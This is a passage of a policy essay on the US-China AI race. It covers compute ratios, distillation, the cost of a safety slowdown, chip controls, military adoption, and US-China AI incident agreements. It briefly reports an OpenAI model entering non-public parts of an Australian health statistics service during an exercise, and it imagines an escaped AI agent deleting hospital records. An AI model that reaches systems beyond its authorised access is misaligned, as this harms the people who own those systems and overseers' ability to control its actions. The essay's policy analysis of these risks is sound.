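According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

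Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, IFP's figures amount to

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R − 6.5

For *R* = 16, this gives 6.5 months, close to Epoch's measurement. Distillation cancels two of the four doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

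ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The larger figure is roughly the sum of Epoch's seven months and IFP's 6.5, and it omits ChinaTalk's own two-month allowance for unreleased models. If that allowance makes the current lead nine months, and following shortens the gap by 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind on its own. But if IFP is right that China would be 13 months behind on its own, following shortens the gap by only four months.

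ChinaTalk suspects following American companies is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where the rider behind faces less wind. Besides distilling, Chinese developers can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply. They can also read about methods American companies have already tested.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, accepts that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, but strongly denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress or that losing access to frontier models would slow it much. If the post is right, China would keep most of its speed while America slowed down.

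One would then have to explain how Chinese companies stay so close with a sixteenth of the compute. They may use it more efficiently, but a better method closes the gap only if it helps the company with fewer chips more than its rival, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. If both sides adopt it, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too.

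A more promising explanation is that 16 is the wrong ratio. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the national advantage at nine to one and one leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. These ratios imply very different leads at 3.25 months per doubling:

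| What is compared | American advantage | Implied lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company with its Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 times | about 6 months |
| Compute landed in each country since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | about 7 times | about 9 months |
| All AI compute (Parrack) | about 9 times | about 10 months |
| Top companies, including rented compute (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | about 16 times | 13 months |

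If the ratio between individual companies is the right one, compute alone explains nearly the whole lead and distillation adds very little, but if IFP's ratio is right, distillation makes a difference of half a year. The table is only a rough check, because IFP worked out its conversion for its own ratio, but it shows that any estimate of distillation's effect depends on whose chips are counted.

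### Giving up some of the compute

A slowdown has to be defined before anyone can estimate its effects. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that in September the industry had not agreed whether to limit capabilities, compute or the balance between developing models and selling them. Limits on compute are the easiest to calculate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models. Parrack's milder proposal would cap the compute used for research and development and let companies keep selling AI.

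He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the increase in chips because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If speed grows as a power of compute, the exponent is

ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The cost of giving up part of it follows:

| Research compute kept | Speed compared with before | Speed compared with the Chinese company |
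|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 86% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 70% | 1.3 times |
| 29% | 53% | equal |
| 25% | 49% | 0.9 times |

An American company could move half of its research compute to safety and security work and still do research about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart. Parrack's figure of 1.9 is a rough guess, but the break-even point doesn't depend on it. If the American company kept 29 per cent of its research compute for research, the two companies would be using the same amount, so they would do research at the same speed whatever the exponent.

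This calculation ignores copying. If American companies improved their models 1.9 times as fast, their lead would have grown every year, but it has stayed around seven months. Chinese companies must be making up the difference, presumably by copying American work.

A more pessimistic calculation assumes that China now improves as fast as America and would continue at that speed. American companies that moved half their research compute to safety work would then lose 0.3 months of their lead every month, so a seven-month lead would last about 23 months and a nine-month lead about 30. American models would end up seven or nine months later than they would otherwise have been, which is the longest delay Amodei's rule allows. In return, the companies would have had about two years or more of that safety work.

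By IFP's figures, in contrast, halving American compute reduces *R* from 16 to 8, which shortens the lead once, by 3.25 months. Cutting compute to a quarter would eliminate the lead, unless following became less useful as the gap narrowed. It probably would, since a developer has little to learn from a model no better than its own. ChinaTalk likewise expects limits on compute to remove a good part of the lead but not all of it.

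Parrack also argues that a slowdown might not delay a company, because haste causes setbacks. This argument fits OpenAI, which has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But one company's experience is weak evidence that caution generally saves as much time as it takes. Even if it does, a company that rushes and has no accident would still finish first.

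### Holding models back

American companies could also keep training at full speed but wait longer before releasing new models. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap, counting unreleased models, might stay the same or even widen.

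If American companies delayed their releases, the gap that customers see would shrink, because Chinese companies would continue their own research and release the results. American companies would lose sales in the meantime, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to China. The delay would also do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

This argument is weaker if the companies can stop distillation in other ways. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk also points out that hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skills. The customer still sees the code and the actions the model takes, and a copier can check the code by running tests.

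If the defences work, the American lead should grow by up to 6.5 months on IFP's figures, leaving more time for a slowdown. But delaying a release would then take almost nothing more away from China, so the same 6.5 months can't be counted as a gain from both the defences and the delay.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and theft

Parrack's favourable ratios compare individual companies, but China could combine its companies' chips in one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. If four Chinese companies with equal research compute pooled it, they would have about 1.14 times as much as one leading American company and would work about 7 per cent faster. The American company would then have no research advantage even before it slowed down.

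American companies could pool their chips too, and the national ratio of nine to one would then apply. Competition law and their own rivalry would make that difficult, whereas Xi could order Chinese companies to pool theirs. But pooling would also cause problems for China, because its companies use different chips and software and need some of their compute for paying customers. Smaller ones such as Moonshot and Zhipu also have to keep releasing models to raise money, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A sensible American limit would end early if China began pooling chips.

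The controls could also fail. According to Mint, IFP estimates that nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply, but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The paper calculates that the November rule on rented computing could add six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, but describes enforcement as uncertain.

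An estimate of six months looks high. Taking away a third of China's usable compute multiplies the American advantage by 1.5, which equals about two months at IFP's rate. The rule could gain more time if it also stopped Chinese companies from renting the newer chips they would otherwise have used next year. There are already signs of an effect at Tencent, whose president has told analysts that model training will slow and updates will be late, according to Mint.

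If leaks instead doubled China's compute, America would lose about 3.25 months of its lead, or half of what IFP estimates that lead to be. A slowdown combined with weak controls could therefore fail even if either alone would be tolerable. China couldn't make up the difference with its own chips for some time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

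The controls therefore depend mostly on American decisions. As 80,000 Hours notes, Sacks argued that "every month counts" against China while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Officials who believe that every month counts should find it easier to restrict chips than to oppose safety work.

Theft could end the American lead overnight. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, writes that frontier companies are not on track to protect their models from theft by a state. This risk is a poor reason to hurry, because spies could steal a hastily built model just as easily, and time spent on security would make theft harder. Even after a theft, American companies would still have more chips to run the model and build its successor.

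But security against spies does not stop distillation. CNAS (2026) warns that once one Chinese developer has used distillation to give its model a new skill, other Chinese developers can distil the skill from that model. A weak point in one American company's defences could therefore help the whole Chinese industry.

### If AI research speeds itself up

These calculations assume that progress will depend on compute much as it has before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar assumption to link compute growth to the length of tasks that AI can complete. It warns that the link would no longer hold if AI systems began improving their own software fast enough for progress to accelerate rapidly without more chips.

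Suppose AI makes research five times as fast once it reaches a certain level, and China will get there seven months after America. If American companies carry on without pausing, then before China reaches that level they will make progress that would have taken 35 months at the old speed. If they pause for three months first, they will make 20 months' worth, which is still nearly three times their present lead. If they pause for seven, both countries will begin the faster research at the same time.

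A month's delay at that point sets a company back five times as much as a month's delay beforehand. This favours doing safety work early, but researchers may only be able to study the most dangerous behaviour in models that have nearly reached that level. In this example, a company could still pause briefly and stay ahead if the estimate of seven months is right. Overestimating by four months would hardly matter in ordinary times, but here it could mean that a three-month pause loses the entire lead.

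Nobody knows whether research will speed up this much. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it would accelerate capabilities. They propose setting thresholds in advance. If AI research crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend the lead over China beforehand, to allow more time for this shift.

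### What months of lead mean for an army

A country can lead in AI models without leading in fielded weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates the competition into compute, models and applications. America's advantage in compute carries over to models, but China is most likely to win in applications, because it already outdoes America in most kinds of advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure.

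A military with an older model could be the first to field it in a weapon. Suppose America builds a model seven months before China, but the Pentagon takes 24 months to put it into a weapon and the PLA takes 12. China would field its weapon 19 months after America built its model, five months before the Pentagon. Those adoption times are invented, but seven months is short by military standards. The Pentagon took 18 months just to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance. The PLA has problems with data, testing and trust, so it might be even slower than the Pentagon. Nobody has published a good comparison of how quickly the two adopt AI.

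The lead matters very little for target recognition and drones, which depend little on frontier models. It matters more for planning and intelligence analysis, where a better model could help within months, once the army has cleared it for secret networks and given it the right data. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese researchers working on military uses of distillation have published experiments with American frontier models from 2023 and 2024. Jamestown regards these experiments as the minimum of what China can do now. They suggest that military researchers found fairly old models worth adapting.

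A few months could matter most in hacking, because operators can use a new model almost as soon as they receive it. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China gains a large lead and uses it to wipe out Americans' bank and brokerage accounts, with no equivalent of nuclear retaliation to deter it. That is too pessimistic about deterrence, since America could respond with sanctions or conventional force. But a large and lasting lead in hacking could plausibly change the balance of power.

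A seven-month lead is a much weaker advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report an Epoch test in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users and identified the flaws they repaired. So a Chinese model that is months behind can still break into a computer that has not received the latest fix. A better American model would find flaws earlier, but this only helps if the fixes reach people in time.

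The number of chips may matter more than the age of the model. Parrack calculates that even with equally good models, America could run about nine times as much AI as China, enough to put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and American companies matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. This argument is strong for work that can be done in data centres, including most cyber defence, but much weaker for a drone that has lost its connection. Most of America's chips also belong to companies with other customers.

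The Pentagon could also have a reason to support delayed releases, though not slower training. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would station military liaisons in frontier companies and stagger the release of breakthrough models, so that the armed forces get them before anyone else. Chinese developers would then have to wait longer to copy them.

There is still no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear number. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei suggested that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that, or a quarter of its lead, on safety. A quarter of today's lead would be about two months, slightly more than the delay Anthropic announced in November.

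The number of months by which America needs to lead would be easier to set for a specific danger. For cyber defence, America would need to be far enough ahead to find the flaws that the next Chinese model could exploit and get the fixes installed. For drones, a lead of any length would not make up for a shortage of factories.

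## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The agreements that Washington and Beijing have reached on AI concern human control over weapons and what the two governments tell each other when an AI system causes trouble. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

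The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the final decision to use them. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. The Lima wording would allow software to detect an apparent attack, recommend a response and show the president how many minutes he had left, as long as a person gave the order. It also leaves out conventional weapons, which could start a nuclear crisis, and provides no way to check that either side complies.

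Both leaders gave up very little by making the promise, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch missiles on its own. The shared written commitment is still useful, because a future leader who wanted such a machine would have to break it.

Neither government appears to have repeated the nuclear sentence at the summits of 2026, though neither has withdrawn it.

### Declarations on military AI

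Both countries have backed away from international declarations on military AI, China earlier than the United States. In February 2023, both supported a "call to action" at the first summit on responsible military use of AI, in The Hague. The United States then promoted its own declaration, which nearly 60 countries, but not China, have endorsed. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

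These texts are not binding, so a government's refusal to sign one reveals little about its military's plans. But a government that won't sign a non-binding declaration is unlikely to sign a treaty on the same subject.

The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations to have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry repeated this position days later. Direct talks are therefore among the few options that both governments still accept.

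### The September summit

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Around then, the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue was part of that month's trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

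Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published short accounts of what he and Trump had agreed on. Stan quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

| | White House | Chinese government and state media |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
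| Next round | by November | in November |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for AI-related incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |

China's comment on the term "super intelligence" comes from a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and seems to be a polite way of declining to adopt it. Taken literally, the term would exclude every existing system, even one that shut down a power station. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the difference probably won't matter much, though a government could exploit it to avoid reporting an accident.

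A bigger problem is that the channel's use has not been clearly defined. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

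A promise to involve humans in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a promise to involve them only in major actions would let a swarm of drones attack a patrol boat by itself, as long as nobody considered that major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the further question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

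The broader promise would be surprising given American policy. It closely resembles one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract, and the administration punished the company for refusing. It would also rule out the swarms that some PLA units have asked for. Trump more likely agreed to the narrower promise, or to a general sentiment that Bessent made sound like a rule.

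The evidence that the two leaders agreed on anything military is weak. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the meeting contains the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would carry out the agreement or check the other's compliance.

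### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened. They may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting.

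Economic officials led the round if it followed September's pattern. United Daily News reports that He and Bessent chaired the first dialogue and that preparations for the next were going through the trade talks. There is no public sign that military officers were due to take part.

The two armed forces hold their own talks, separate from those on AI. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The article covers rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and ways to avoid miscalculation, but not AI. The people who discuss AI incidents may therefore know nothing about military AI, because those who do are in the military talks instead.

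Including AI in the trade talks puts it before Bessent and He, who have met often and have their leaders' attention, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to every trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its new restrictions on chips and rented computing, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi nonetheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. But Beijing has broken off security talks over other disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

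### What the incident channel needs

Installing a telephone line between two capitals is easier than making sure that whoever answers knows what has happened.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a system designed for this. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it generally gives them 15 days, which is far too long in an international crisis. China requires operators of important networks to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but that rule applies to the operator of the damaged network, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

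The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

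An accident in June 2026 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If this had happened to a Chinese government website, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them. With a high one, a government might find a foreign AI agent in its network, hear nothing from the other government and assume the intrusion was deliberate.

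Each side would also need staff who understood the technology and were on duty around the clock. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could provide them. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The other difficulty is that a useful alert might have to reveal sensitive information. It would describe which systems were affected, whether the agent was still active and how to stop it, and it might also have to disclose the software flaw the agent had used. The recipient could then repair its own computers, or use the flaw to attack computers that were still unrepaired. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such information. According to EconoTimes, Chan said that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal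 nothing sensitive.

### A hospital and an agent of unknown origin

Suppose an AI agent enters a Chicago hospital's network, deletes patient records and shuts down equipment. Nobody knows who launched it. The hospital's technicians would notice first and call a security company and the FBI. Hours or days later, investigators might discover that the agent used an open-weight Chinese model running on rented servers in Singapore.

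The model's developer probably could not help, because it can't see what other people do with copies of its model. Washington would now have to decide whether to contact Beijing. EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That works when a company knows its own agent has escaped, but not here, because a Chinese model is not necessarily under Chinese control and Beijing may not know that anything has happened, so the victim would have to call and ask.

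The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording for nuclear accidents in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. An AI agreement that also covered unexplained incidents would apply to those involving an AI agent that neither side recognised.

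Nobody has announced who would make the call. If the channel is set up like the dialogue, a Treasury official would presumably contact someone who works for He Lifeng. That person would have to ask China's internet regulator, its AI companies and possibly the PLA. If a Chinese company admitted that one of its experiments had gone wrong, it could explain how to stop the agent. Washington would have good reason to believe the admission, since few governments would falsely confess to something as serious as disabling a hospital.

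A denial would be worth far less. Suppose that criminals cause 80 per cent of such incidents, civilian laboratories 10 per cent and the Chinese military the other 10 per cent. Beijing admits nine out of ten civilian accidents but never a military one. It would then issue a denial in 91 per cent of cases:

0.80 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.91

The chance that the military was responsible, given a denial, would be 0.10 / 0.91, or about 11 per cent, so Washington would have learned almost nothing from the denial. The percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever a government admits most civilian accidents and conceals all military ones.

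A government whose military had released the agent would have strong reasons to stay silent. A confession would reveal that its hackers had access to foreign networks and how they had obtained it. The government might also have to convince an angry opponent that the damage was an accident. The Chinese officials on the channel might not know about the release, since the PLA answers to the party's Central Military Commission and not to the vice-premier who handles trade. American officials would have the same incentives, and the US military's hackers would not necessarily tell the Treasury what they were doing.

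If the agent disrupted a military network instead of a hospital, the victim might also prefer not to report it, because doing so would reveal to the other side that the network was vulnerable and that the disruption was working. Commanders would have to decide whether an attack had begun. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

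Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach both leaders. That seems right, especially because Xi is the only person with authority over both the Chinese officials in the dialogue and the PLA. But it depends on the other side answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

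The channel is therefore most likely to help with civilian accidents, where the responsible government has the least to hide. It is still worth having, because American companies had several such accidents in 2026, and a similar one involving China could easily be mistaken for an attack.

### How far the talks can go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. At a panel reported on by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

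Others have similarly modest hopes. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's purchase requests, told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. By that reasoning, American officials who fear that talks would help China catch up have the least reason to worry while the United States is ahead.

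Confidence-building measures usually work by repetition. If each government accurately reported several small accidents, the other would have some reason to believe the next report. The public record of this channel contains no accident reports, so the channel has not yet built any confidence.

The agreements do not restrain research. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and either country could build an automated launch system without violating it as long as nobody switched the system on. The September agreement provides for talks. Even on Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding would limit how armies use AI, but not what they may develop or buy. He said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form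 of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

Prominent Chinese experts don't want to slow down either. At a forum in Hong Kong, soon after Amodei and Altman published their essays of 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, argued that development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also opposed a slowdown, but suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The incident channel lacks mandatory reports, and Chinese companies could file them without delaying any models.

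Testing before release is the topic most likely to lead to some restraint. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for such testing, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary didn't list the subject. However, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required the same tests, a dangerous model would reach the public later or not at all. The tests would not affect a model that an army built for its own use and never released.

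## How a limit could be checked when military programmes are secret

A joint slowdown would need terms that Beijing could accept and a way for each country to check on the other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) propose such terms. They assume that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington must be ready to stop holding China back and to use the threat of holding it back to get an agreement.

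### Chips in exchange for a slower pace

Goldstein and Salib propose a bargain, summarised in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, in which the United States would give up its chip controls and both it and China would slow the development of frontier AI. If China refused, the controls would presumably continue.

Goldstein and Salib had already argued for collaboration instead of a race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). Their new proposal differs sharply from Amodei's plan, which keeps the chip controls and never lets China pull ahead. They think that "accepting U.S.-China parity is likely the price" of an agreement, and they admit that without throttling, China could quickly catch up or even take the lead. According to the Institute for Progress's figures, China would need about four times its present compute to close the gap if America's stayed the same.

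Neither country would want to move first. If Washington lifted its chip controls at once, China could take the chips and keep racing. If Chinese companies slowed down first, Washington could keep the controls anyway. The two could instead agree that Washington would allow the sale of a batch of chips after each period in which both had kept to the limit. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) recommended something similar for Nvidia's H200 chip, with limited sales and each shipment used as leverage. Washington can't take back chips after they are delivered, so its influence would always depend on the next batch.

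Some people who want an agreement would keep chips out of it. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) opposes any package deal and argues that safety talks should be insulated from economic rivalry, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Its more modest aim is for each side to know what the other fears and is doing about it. Keeping chips out is sensible for incident alerts but would be much harder for a slowdown, because a limit on training is largely a limit on how people may use chips.

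Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that Washington should slow Chinese AI now, with a bilateral agreement as the ultimate goal. A longer lead would give American negotiators more to trade, but it might also make them less willing to trade it. Qian writes that American policies imply that the right size for the lead is "the larger, the better". An official who believes that will never think it is time to accept parity.

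ChinaTalk raises a different doubt about giving up so much for an agreement. If American companies can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, Washington could regulate them without China's consent. But a long slowdown would use up that lead and leave Washington with less to offer China.

### Would the threat work?

There is good evidence that the chip controls hurt China. *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, says that China's clearest request before the September summit was for looser controls, and that it had also asked for restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to be eased. Phillips-Robins wrote in December 2025 that the H200 was about 30 per cent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

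It is less clear that Washington would keep the controls in place. Trump announced the H200 sales, seemingly without getting anything from China in return. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of them each, though no chips had shipped. In the 2025 trade war, China retaliated effectively and Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably expect to get looser controls by waiting, without conceding anything.

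China's reaction to the H200 offer is also a problem for the proposal. Tech Trenches reports that Beijing told companies to pause their orders and steered them to domestic chips. The companies evidently still want American hardware, since some rent it and others are suspected of smuggling it. But a government that fears being cut off has good reason to refuse chips that Washington sells as leverage, and each threat to throttle makes that fear more reasonable.

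China would also have to believe that Washington would lift its export controls. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more of them to the annual defence bill. Writing controls into law would make the threat more credible, because a president couldn't drop them at will, but for the same reason he might be unable to trade them away. Even if the controls were lifted, the next president could restore them after Chinese companies had already given up a year of progress.

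A threat that worked could be dangerous, because an ultimatum to slow down or stay behind would confirm Chinese military writers' fear of lasting American dominance. Four years of chip controls have led to economic retaliation but no military response, which is mildly reassuring. The worst time to tighten the controls would be when Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance, which is when FP Analytics feared sabotage or a move against Taiwan. So it is safer for Washington to threaten to keep the present controls than to threaten new ones.

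Throttling would also be the penalty for cheating. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a secret training run that nobody discovered, and would lose *P* if the other side discovered it and throttling resumed. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as (1 − p)G < pP, which simplifies to

p > G / (G + P)

If China would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any chance of discovery above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be above 91 per cent. Washington could therefore make up for a weak threat only with better inspections, and the threat will weaken as China learns to make its own advanced chips.

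### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects Chinese statements in favour of coordination. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, so it had every reason to look for such statements. The most authoritative comes from Xi, who told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

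These statements show that Chinese leaders think loss of control is worth mentioning in public. But none of the officials quoted offers to slow down, limit compute or admit inspectors. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences comes closest, having signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, though he doesn't speak for the government.

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) explains why Beijing may see little point in a slowdown. Chinese AI companies have less compute and believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. If Chan is right, China would be slowing down mostly to get the chips, so Goldstein and Salib's offer would have to be generous.

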